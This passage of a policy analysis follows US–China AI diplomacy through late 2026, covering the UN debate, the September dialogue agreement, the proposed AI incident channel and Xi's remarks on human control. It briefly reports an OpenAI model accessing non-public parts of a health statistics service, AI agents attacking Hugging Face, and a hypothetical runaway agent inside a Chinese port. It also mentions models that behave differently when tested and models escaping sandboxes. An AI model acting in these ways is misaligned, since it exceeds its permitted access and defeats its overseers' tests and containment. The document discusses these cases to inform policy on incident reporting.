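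This answer works if the two forums have different purposes. China and the United States can tell each other about accidents or compare ways of testing models without making rules for anyone else. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended roughly this kind of dialogue, a modest exchange of technical practices with no negotiated deal.

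It works less well if the two countries agree on something substantial. A shared standard for keeping powerful models away from criminals would soon affect every country that uses American or Chinese models, whether or not the UN had discussed it. Bessent had spoken of rolling out American practices to the world, which the Chinese position rules out. Beijing would face the same objection if it helped write the standard.

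A practical argument supports Beijing's position, though. About 90 percent of the computing power of the biggest machines is in the United States and China, so UN rules that those two countries did not accept would have little effect on the most advanced systems. Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met in July to discuss the summer's summits doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September without US–China cooperation on particular issues. On this view, the UN's work depends on the bilateral talks. Developing countries may find that convincing, but it also means that their equal vote counts for less than Ma and Sun suggested.

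### Washington's objection

The Trump administration rejects the idea of the main channel. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, in New Delhi in February. Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that countries have different needs and should therefore govern AI locally. He said that international bureaucracies slow the spread of a technology that poor countries need, and that rules made in the name of safety protect dominant companies. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining a "general atmosphere of fear".

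This exaggerates the UN's work. The Geneva meeting produced a summary by its two chairs and no binding rules, and the scientific panel deliberately made no policy recommendations. The governments there did not seem especially frightened either. In the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most others put safety first.

Kratsios also said that centralised control could make AI a tool of tyranny, an argument that is harder to answer than his others. Authoritarian governments have the same vote at the UN as any other, and a consensus that includes them is unlikely to restrict how states watch their own citizens. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

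Washington is open to some kinds of cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in early June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Helberg was talking about allies and partners, but the same reasoning would also allow for a dialogue with China. Later that month the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Washington prefers groups that it can choose, as Beijing does with WAICO.

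### Does the UN position serve Chinese influence?

American critics think China's enthusiasm for the UN is mostly strategy. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to "blunt U.S. leadership in AI" and win goodwill, especially while the United States is withdrawing. Most UN members are developing countries that want cheaper access to AI and dislike export restrictions. A forum that gives them equal standing will therefore tend to produce texts that suit Beijing, and a consensus requirement would also let China block any rule it disliked.

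Chinese officials are aware of the charge. The day before Xi's speech, a CCTV reporter at the Foreign Ministry briefing asked about claims that China wanted to use the Shanghai conference to gain dominance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026).

A position can serve China's interests and still be right. Nepal and Namibia lack computing power, and they knew this without hearing it from Beijing. Washington seeks influence too. CSIS describes the US export programme as an effort to have the world adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. Kratsios defined "AI sovereignty" much as Jia did, as a country's freedom to use the best technology available, and each man was confident that this would be his own country's technology. If the United States wants less Chinese influence at the UN, it could send more senior people.

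A better test is whether Beijing supports the UN when doing so would reduce China's control, and critics have some evidence that it does not. In the session where Jia spoke, delegates from Nepal, Bangladesh and Botswana asked for a global AI fund for developing countries, which Guterres had proposed. Jia listed China's own initiatives and did not mention the fund. Eleven days later, Xi offered training and technology through programmes that China designs and can direct to friendly countries. This help is useful, and many donors work the same way, but it does not use the UN as its main channel.

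WAICO has not yet brought Beijing much influence either. Participants at the July expert meeting noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Kazakhstan's president went to Shanghai only weeks after his country joined Pax Silica, which is consistent with Jia's statement that nobody should have to take sides.

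### What officials said about the dialogue

Chinese officials had little to report on the dialogue itself. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, thought it might begin just before the Shanghai conference, which would have let Beijing present its talks with Washington and its plans for the world in the same week. The dialogue had still not begun when the conference ended.

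On 24 July a reporter asked Lin Jian about Trump's remark that he and Xi would discuss AI. Lin said China was willing to work with the United States to implement the "important consensus" that the presidents had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). He did not confirm that Xi would discuss AI or explain what the consensus was. If he meant the May agreement to hold talks, he was only saying that China was still willing to hold them.

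Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Ambassador Perdue in Beijing on August 26. Both men spoke about preparing for high-level exchanges, and Wang wanted to "remove disruptions" to them. The ministry's readout, *Wang Yi Meets with Ambassador of the United States to China* (2026), does not mention AI. But it is short and general and also leaves out trade, so the omission is weak evidence that the AI talks were in trouble.

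At the ministry's briefing on 7 September, an Agence France-Presse reporter said that China and the United States had spoken of holding an AI dialogue within weeks. The reporter asked spokesperson Mao Ning to confirm this, to say whether it would be in the middle of the month, and to describe what China expected from it. Mao replied in one sentence that the two sides were maintaining communication on AI. Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster, published the questions and the reply.

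Mao did not answer any of the three questions. The reporter had asked about a "dialogue" (*duihua*, 对话), the word in the May agreement, but Mao replied with "communication" (*goutong*, 沟通), which could mean anything from a negotiating session to an email between embassies. Her sentence would have been true whether a meeting was set for the following week or officials were still arguing about the agenda. She also did not say which officials were in contact or how long they had been talking.

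She did say that contact was continuing, which would have been misleading if the two governments had stopped speaking about AI. Lin had offered less in May, when he had "no information". Her silence about mid-September was compatible with the rumour but added very little support for it. The ministry sometimes denies stories outright, and she did not deny this one, but it also often refuses to confirm meetings that do take place, including, for a time, Trump's visit to Beijing.

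Xinhua put Mao's sentence in the headline of *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026) and wrote that she was responding to reports of a possible dialogue in the coming weeks. It left out the questions about the date and China's expectations, so readers could not tell that she had not answered either.

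## September 2026: the first talks, Xi's visit to Washington and the formal agreement

On 7 September, less than two weeks before the talks, Mao Ning declined to give a date for them. The American side was more open about the timing. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the governments would discuss AI before Xi's visit to the United States. On 16 September Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China that weekend.

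### New York, 20 September

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent met for about eight hours on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. It was the eighth round of the trade consultation mechanism, which the two men lead and in which their governments bargain over tariffs, rare earths and farm goods. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang, whom Beijing had just promoted to a senior post in international trade, also took part, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026), a report by Agence France-Presse.

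Xinhua's readout, which appeared in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has four paragraphs. The last is a single sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Xinhua called the economic exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" but used no adjective for the AI dialogues. China Daily took its headline from the sentence on AI, although the article is mostly about trade.

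Bessent gave reporters more detail. He said the two sides had discussed a way to communicate about AI called the "US-China AI dialogue", that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents serious enough to affect national security, and that the two sides had agreed to meet again. The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent described the officials as picking up where they "left off in Beijing", which ties the talks to Trump's visit in May rather than to anything that happened under Biden.

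Bessent described an American proposal and did not claim that China had accepted it, so Xinhua not mentioning it is weak evidence that China was reluctant. Xi was also due at the White House four days later, and Chinese officials normally leave such announcements to the leaders' meeting.

### Why the talks could be called "first"

On 24 September, a few hours before Trump welcomed Xi, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong told reporters that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI", as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

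In its preview of the Beijing summit, Fudan University called the Geneva talks of May 2024 the "first round of intergovernmental AI dialogue".

In the Chinese text published by the Securities Times, He Yadong said that "under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (在中美经贸磋商机制下), the two sides held their first dialogue (首次对话) on AI. The opening phrase makes his statement accurate. The earlier talks in Geneva were not part of the trade mechanism, since the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side there. The newspaper left the phrase out of its headline and first paragraph, so readers who stopped there would think that the two governments had never talked about AI before.

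The talks were also the first under Trump, as the Washington Examiner had pointed out in July. Both governments had some reason to call the talks "first". Trump did not want to be seen continuing a Biden project, and Beijing had gained little from the Geneva talks except a chance to protest.

In May the ministry left it unclear whether the presidents were starting a new dialogue or restarting the old one. In September Chinese officials spoke of a "first" dialogue and then of "establishing" one, which suggests a new start. Under this wording, Chinese negotiators can still raise the 2024 subjects, but they can't claim that those subjects are already on the agenda.

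### From diplomats to the trade team

The change of officials probably matters more than the numbering. In Geneva, Chinese diplomats protested against American restrictions to a team of American AI specialists who had no power to lift them. He Lifeng and Bessent negotiate over restrictions, and their teams had already suspended some on each side in the Kuala Lumpur truce of 2025. If China wants more advanced chips, or fewer American rules about them, these are the officials who have something to offer in return.

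This makes it easier to negotiate over the chip controls, but also to use AI safety as leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, argued that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease its controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. It said the United States had also rejected such a deal in 2024.

A sound argument supports Carnegie's position. Washington can't recall a chip once it has reached a Chinese data centre, while a government can later drop a safety commitment or quietly break it. Beijing could answer that it can't take back information about an accident in a Chinese laboratory either, and that it would be giving this information to a rival who is trying to slow it down. Both points suggest starting with exchanges of the same kind of thing, such as one incident report for another, because an exchange of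 safety promises for hardware is much harder to balance.

No such deal emerged in September. China's list of the summit's results does not mention chips under trade or AI. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that the two sides had deferred technology restrictions, tariffs and rare earths to the next round of trade negotiations. Before the summit, Chinese commentators had predicted that Washington would further tighten its controls on Chinese AI, according to Asia Times (2026).

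The same commentators, and state media, said that the Trump administration called for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China signed up 28 partner countries at the Shanghai conference in July. But Trump and Xi had agreed to hold the talks two months before that conference, which counts against this explanation. The commentators' view that Washington wanted something from the talks is better supported, since Bessent proposed the notification mechanism.

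Handling AI alongside trade also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. Bessent said during the visit that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, and American officials complained about slow deliveries of rare earths. Bessent also said that the trade truce, due to expire in November, would be extended by only two months. Trade officials would therefore have to renegotiate it around the end of the year, about when they were supposed to be starting an AI dialogue. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks between He and Bessent would probably suffer too.

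MacCarthy and Schonander called the Geneva talks a "mismatch" between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats, and warned that it could happen again. In New York both sides sent economic officials, so the delegations matched, but possibly neither included technical experts. The officials named in the Xinhua and Agence France-Presse reports all work on trade or finance. Specialists may have attended in support or met separately, but for Geneva the governments had at least listed the Chinese agencies taking part.

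A vice-premier and a treasury secretary can agree to set up a channel and have the rank to make their ministries use it, but they can't work out by themselves how to tell whether an AI agent has escaped its developer's control. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Bessent said future discussions might cover protocols for that danger and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both subjects would require engineers, and the second would also require biologists.

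It is also uncertain whether the trade team will keep the dialogue. He Yadong said that China would stay in close contact with Washington on follow-up work under the trade mechanism, and the Global Times headline suggests that this includes AI. But two days later the official list of results had the trade mechanism as item 5 and the AI dialogue as item 7, with no link between them. Either the governments had decided to separate the two, or the drafters gave AI its own line only because it was new.

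### Xi in Washington

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump hosted him at the White House for a welcome ceremony, a formal meeting and a state dinner. Xi told Trump that he was ready to "steer the giant ship of China-U.S. relationship on a steady course", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026).

Before the meeting, Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, told Agence France-Presse that a continued truce was one of the only things to hope for in the short term. Afterwards, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed the launch of the AI dialogue among the results and technology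 competition among the unresolved questions.

Washington announced the AI agreement first. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit at 11:29 pm on Friday 25 September, late the next morning in Beijing. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-paragraph item, followed about six hours later, at 5:24 pm Beijing time. In May the Foreign Ministry had made the first formal announcement.

Xinhua published the full list that evening in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI dialogue comes seventh, after cooperation against drugs and before the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. The order probably does not reflect importance, since a recollection of the Second World War comes fourth, ahead of trade.

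### The two texts compared

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the main American wording, which is very close to the Chinese version.

| | China's text (Xinhua) | American text (Berkowitz) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to AI" | "risks and benefits related to SI" |
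| Next meeting | In November 2026 | By November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | No agreement mentioned | Both sides will say "super intelligence" or "SI" |

Both governments used the phrases "risks and benefits related to" and "bilateral communication channel for", so officials had almost certainly agreed on an English text, in which each government then used its own word for the technology. This is a big change from May, when Guo and Bessent had agreed only that there would be talks.

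The common text is also narrower than what either government had said in May. It omits Guo's "common welfare", Bessent's references to non-state actors and American values, and China's complaint about restrictions. The word "risks" is new in Beijing's description of the dialogue; Guo had not used it when he announced the agreement. The word "benefits" gives Chinese officials an opening to talk about development and therefore chips.

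According to the Chinese text, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views", which the governments can do simply by meeting. But the September agreement, unlike the May one, can be checked by whether the next meeting takes place in the agreed month and whether the channel exists.

Xinhua calls the November meeting the "next" one, so Beijing was counting New York as the first. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, in a report carried by the Express Tribune, wrote that the "first talks" would take place in November. The reports differ only on whether to count the New York talks, which took up part of a day of trade negotiations before the dialogue formally existed.

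On 20 September Bessent called the planned incident channel a "notification mechanism", but on the 26th both governments called it a "communication channel". The first term suggests that each government would be expected to tell the other about incidents, while the second means only that they would have a way to get in touch. Chinese negotiators may have asked for the change, since the original proposal was American, but American officials could also have become reluctant to report accidents at American companies to Beijing. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

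CBS called the AI channel an "AI safety channel" in its headline, but that phrase does not appear in China's text. An AI incident could be a cyberattack or a military accident as well as a technical safety failure. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" on crisis communication for military emergencies in general. Xinhua reported this in a separate paragraph after the eight numbered items, so the AI channel and the military one appear to be different projects.

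### "Super intelligence" and the written answer of 26 September

The only open disagreement was about what to call the talks. On 20 September Bessent had called them the "US-China AI dialogue", while China's name for them puts China first. The White House changed its terminology during the week, adopting "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that the two leaders had agreed to use it.

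The Foreign Ministry responded with a written question and answer, which the Beijing News published at 18:23 on 26 September, an hour after Xinhua first reported the agreement. The published text identifies neither the reporter nor the spokesperson. The reporter asked for China's reaction to the American side's use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" when presenting the results of the visit.

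The ministry replied in three sentences, according to the Chinese text reproduced on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. It said that the presidents had discussed AI in depth, and that China "attaches importance to" the American position on wording and "respects" the American term. It added that AI is still developing and that all parties can exchange views and "seek consensus" in light of the latest situation.

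This is a polite refusal. The ministry respected the term as an American one but kept using *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, in the same sentence. Its reference to seeking a consensus implies that there isn't one yet. The ministry also spoke of "all parties" (*ge fang*, 各方) rather than "the two sides" (*shuangfang*, 双方), which suggests that two governments can't rename a technology for everyone else.

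The ministry was also careful not to contradict Trump. The question was only about the term the Americans had used, not the White House's claim that Xi had agreed to it, so the ministry did not have to say whether that claim was true. Perhaps Xi had told Trump that he did not mind what the Americans called the technology, and the White House took this as agreement. That would explain both accounts, though neither government has described the conversation. In any case, the Chinese side did not act as if it had promised to change its vocabulary.

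The English version is slightly cooler in tone. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) says the parties may seek consensus "in light of how the process may evolve", which defers any consensus to a later stage of the technology, while the Chinese version refers to the present situation.

The two governments appear to mean the same thing by different words. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly everything, but American agencies use it as a new term for AI in general. In November the US standards agency, NIST, published a bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), in which "SI incidents" include cyberattacks on existing systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. If the White House had meant the term in the researchers' sense, there would have been no incidents to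 report through the incident channel in September 2026, and the dialogue would have been about a future technology.

Beijing still had good reasons not to switch to the American term. China had spent three years promoting "AI governance" at the UN and had just founded an organisation with AI in its name. The American term also draws attention to the most powerful systems, which most countries will never build, and away from the everyday uses that Chinese diplomats offer to developing countries. Trump probably likes the term because it makes the technology sound like something to win.

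### "Respect, fairness, and reciprocity"

The first item on China's list is the two sides' agreement to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". This formula for the whole relationship now includes the phrase "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

Most of the added wording came from the American side. The White House's *Fact Sheet* of 17 May had already said that Trump and Xi wanted such a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Guo did not include those words when he explained the formula the next day. By September Beijing had accepted them, with "respect" added before them.

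The word "respect" almost certainly came from the Chinese side. Xinhua's readout of the New York talks and the Commerce Ministry's statement of 24 September both begin their list of principles with "mutual respect", followed by peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation. The title of the September fact sheet refers only to a "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China". For Chinese officials, respect usually includes accepting the "red lines" that Xie repeated in June.

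Trump often uses the word "reciprocity" about trade, and the list includes a "reciprocal tariff reduction" on $30 billion of goods. Applying reciprocity to AI could help either government. Washington could demand that China report its AI accidents in return for hearing about American ones. Chinese negotiators might not object, since Cai Cuihong had already asked for reciprocal exchanges of this kind. China could also ask why American companies may buy Chinese rare earths while Chinese companies may not freely buy American chips, and Washington could respond by bringing up Manus.

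"Fairness" can also be read in different ways. Beijing already used the word to argue against the chip controls, and can now cite it from a text that Washington has also agreed to. But an American negotiator will say that refusing to arm a rival is not unfair.

The governments did not define any of the three terms. Because the relationship is supposed to rest on them, either government can cite a lack of respect or fairness as a reason to do less, including about AI.

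### Guo's reply of 28 September

Guo used the longer formula at the Foreign Ministry briefing on Monday 28 September. A reporter, probably the Anadolu correspondent whose question the agency mentions, said that a bilateral mechanism was closer to the model the United States advocated and asked whether this marked a shift in China's position on global AI governance. The reporter also asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) paraphrases both questions. Xinhua reported only the second, leaving out the suggestion that China's position might have shifted.

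Guo did not answer yes or no to either question, but his reply amounts to no on both. He said China had "always" taken a constructive part in global governance and "consistently" held that the UN should be the main channel. Spokespeople use such words to deny a shift without repeating the accusation. If the UN is the main channel, a dialogue between two countries can't be sufficient.

Guo turned to the dialogue itself only after this, introducing it with "at the same time". He called it an "important pathway" to AI for good. He also gave a reason unrelated to AI, that the dialogue was an inherent part of the relationship the presidents wanted.

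The reporter's premise was only partly right. The Trump administration does prefer small groups to the UN, but the US did not invent bilateral talks, and China had combined them with support for the UN since Geneva. The September agreement contains no rules that other countries would have to follow, so it does not take over anything that Beijing wants the UN to do.

The reporter could have made a stronger case by citing the details. China had agreed to an incident channel that the US first proposed. It had also accepted a description of the dialogue that mentioned neither the UN nor developing countries, and had left its public protest about restrictions out of the text. China's 2024 readout had included both the UN and the protest. Beijing had changed what it was willing to sign, even if its stated policy had not changed. These concessions may have been easy to make, because Guo could still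 restate the policy publicly two days later.

He also left some flexibility about which channels the talks would use. In the Global Times translation, China will communicate with Washington "through the intergovernmental dialogue channel on AI". Xinhua's version includes both the dialogue "and other channels", which matches the Chinese headline in National Business Daily. The other channels could include the new line for incidents or He Lifeng's trade talks, where the two sides had discussed AI eight days earlier.

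## October to December 2026: the incident channel, the Shenzhen meeting and human control of AI

In September the two governments promised to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. By mid-November neither had published any rules for the channel. The public record from that autumn consists mainly of speeches, press briefings and one sentence from Xi to Trump about keeping AI under human control.

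### What is known about the channel

Almost all the detail comes from Bessent. After the New York talks, he told CNBC that the dialogue would include an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. He wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, and named runaway agents and non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he said that either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models. He said one aim of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

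The misunderstanding he had in mind was probably one government mistaking an accident for an attack. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network looks much the same to the victim whether a spy agency sent it or a company lost control of it during a test. A quick message from the other government might stop the victim from retaliating.

Chinese officials confirmed in September that the incident channel would exist but did not describe it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

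The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so their leaders could exchange written messages quickly. The AI channel has a similar purpose, but neither government has said it would connect the presidents.

A closer precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The trigger for a warning was narrow, and both sides understood it the same way. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing have no such shared criteria for AI and no common understanding of how to respond to an alert.

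Whoever answers an alert needs to understand the technology and be able to reach someone with authority at any hour. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and He Lifeng's trade team all have some claim to the job. The trade officials negotiated the channel, but they are not an obvious choice to determine whether an AI agent is still running. The officials also have to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

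### A hypothetical incident

Two cases suggest what the channel might have to handle. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models accessed non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that individual records had been affected. Bessent brought up another case, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He held OpenAI's management responsible.

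Suppose the next runaway agent also belongs to an American company and gets into the computers of a Chinese port. It copies some cargo schedules and tries passwords on the system that runs the cranes, but nothing breaks. The company notices after six hours and shuts the agent down. By then the port's engineers have seen an intruder working from American IP addresses.

The company would first have to tell Washington. Neither government has said whether, or how quickly, developers must report such events for the channel. If the company waits for its lawyers to finish their review, the alert may arrive after Chinese officials have drawn their own conclusions.

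Washington would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. It was not serious enough judged by the damage, but the agent could have dropped a container on someone if it had guessed the right password. A threshold based on damage would exclude near misses like this one, although engineers can learn a lot from them. If the threshold were based on what might have happened, there would be many more alerts, and the officials receiving them might stop paying attention.

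The sender would also have to decide what to put in the message. The port's engineers would want to know how the agent got in and whether it had left anything behind. A full answer would help them clean up their network, but it would also show a rival what an American model can do and might reveal a flaw in software that American ports use too.

Beijing could not easily check the story, and a government whose spies had been caught inside a port would also have every reason to call it a laboratory accident. Washington could offer the agent's activity logs, but the company would probably object, and neither government has mentioned such an arrangement. Neither has publicly promised to hold off retaliating while the two sides talk.

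The port might also raise the alarm first. Bessent's description suggests that each government would use the channel to report on its own models. He has not said whether Beijing could use it to ask if a particular agent was American, or whether Washington would have to reply.

Open models would cause a different problem. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, a criminal in a third country downloads them, and an agent built on the model attacks an American hospital. The developer can't switch the agent off and may not know it exists. Bessent worries about non-state actors, so he would presumably want an alert. Chinese officials could reasonably reply that they cannot keep track of every copy of a program that anyone can download.

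### Expert proposals in October

At a Brookings Institution event on 6 October, American specialists discussed how the two governments might begin. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing". The two sides would exchange limited information about incidents that worried them, some of it already public, and expand the arrangement over time, rather than first negotiating what each must disclose.

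This would avoid most of the difficulties of the port case. Officials could go through the attack on Hugging Face, for example, and tell each other when they would have wanted a call. Such cases are no longer urgent, so this would be a rehearsal, but the channel may need one first. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a piece for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, likewise calls for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals.

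Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges that would not commit either country to binding limits. His examples were methods for judging the risk of losing control of a system and for testing models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. Such behaviour could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. Sheehan also asked how to build "sandboxes" (closed test environments) that would actually contain advanced models, which developers in both countries need to know. The exchanges would require care, because a detailed account of how a model escaped from one sandbox could help someone break out of another.

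James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Arms control treaties typically limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects.

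The experts had modest hopes for the November meeting. Sheehan wanted it to turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and to produce a way to communicate about fast-moving, cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. The governments had already agreed to both on paper in September.

An alert system is useful to both countries because the gap between their models is narrowing. In early October Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models scored about 3 percent below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with about 9 percent below in May. If that is right, the first serious accident could happen in either country.

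### Bessent and Xie at the same dinner

On 10 November Bessent and Ambassador Xie Feng spoke in New York at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen nine days later.

Bessent set out a rough agenda for the AI talks. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". In May he had spoken of putting American practices and values into the technology and rolling them out to the world. An exchange is easier for Beijing to accept because it implies that the Americans might also learn from China.

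Testing before release matters most for open models, which Chinese companies specialise in, because developers can't withdraw a faulty open model after releasing it. Chinese developers might therefore have to do more than American ones to meet shared expectations about testing, although Bessent did not propose any rule.

Bessent said that the two countries should have "no illusions about the differences" between them and that their interests would not always coincide. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he also said that the United States wanted to reduce the risks of trading with China without cutting economic ties.

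Xie talked about the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy urges joint efforts to advance steady, sustained development* (2026) reports that he hoped for a future in which cooperation is "the mainstay", competition stays within proper limits and the two sides manage their differences. He called for more exchanges in science and technology, among other fields. He does not mention AI in Xinhua's report or the embassy's summary, though in June he had urged American executives to make good use of the AI dialogue.

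This doesn't show much, because an anniversary dinner is not an occasion for announcing an agenda, and Xie may have mentioned AI in a passage that neither account includes. But as in May and September, the American official described what the talks would cover, while his Chinese counterpart described the relationship they were supposed to fit into.

Xie explained how he understood the three words the governments had added in September to the formula for the relationship. He linked respect to observing "red lines", fairness to a "race to the top", and reciprocity to mutual benefit. Before the May summit, he had used "race to the top" specifically about AI safety.

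Bessent's version of the formula was "balance and reciprocity", and he meant something stricter by reciprocity than Xie did. He quoted Samuel Shaw, the first American consul in China, on commerce proceeding "in all cases equal", and complained that the United States depended too much on foreign supply and China on foreign demand. Applied to AI, Xie's meaning would allow each side to gain something different, while Bessent's would let an American negotiator insist on one Chinese incident report for each American one.

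Chinese audiences could learn about Bessent's plans for the alert channel and the exchange on testing from Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), which put the Chinese term for "super intelligence" in quotation marks. Xinhua's *US officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026) began its account of Bessent's speech with how often the two presidents were meeting.

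### Complaints before the summit

China Daily answered Bessent in an editorial on 12 November. In its Chinese summary, the newspaper welcomed dialogue as a way to manage risk but argued that Washington contradicts itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. These positions can be consistent, because a government can want a warning about a runaway agent without wanting to sell the other country its best chips. The newspaper also called for putting cooperation first, keeping competition within limits and controlling differences, which closely follows Xie's wording of two days earlier.

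The same day, the BBC asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning how China would react if a scandal at Nvidia led to tighter limits on technology exports. The New York Times had reported that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that this had compromised national security or company secrets.

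Mao replied that Washington should stop inventing stories about Chinese spies "as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026). She did not threaten any response, and said in the same answer that China was ready to carry out what the presidents had agreed.

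On 16 November a reporter asked Mao whether an AI agreement between the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming summit. In China News Service's account, the reporter called it an agreement on supply chains. In the state television version, which Yicai published, the reporter asked about a declaration on AI. Mao called AI the common wealth of all humanity. She said nobody should divide the field along ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" circles, and that all parties should promote the development and governance of AI for the common good.

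That is a clear objection to the agreement, though she did not name the United States or its partners. She did not answer the question about the presidents' summit, saying only that the two sides were in communication about it. Beijing could therefore criticise the agreement without making the summit depend on it.

### Xi's words in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that their countries should "strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks" of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

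Xi's emphasis was almost the opposite of Guo's in May. When Guo announced the dialogue, he put development before governance, spoke of the welfare of the international community and mentioned no danger. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke only of danger and did not mention AI's benefits, developing countries or the UN, or connect safety to chips.

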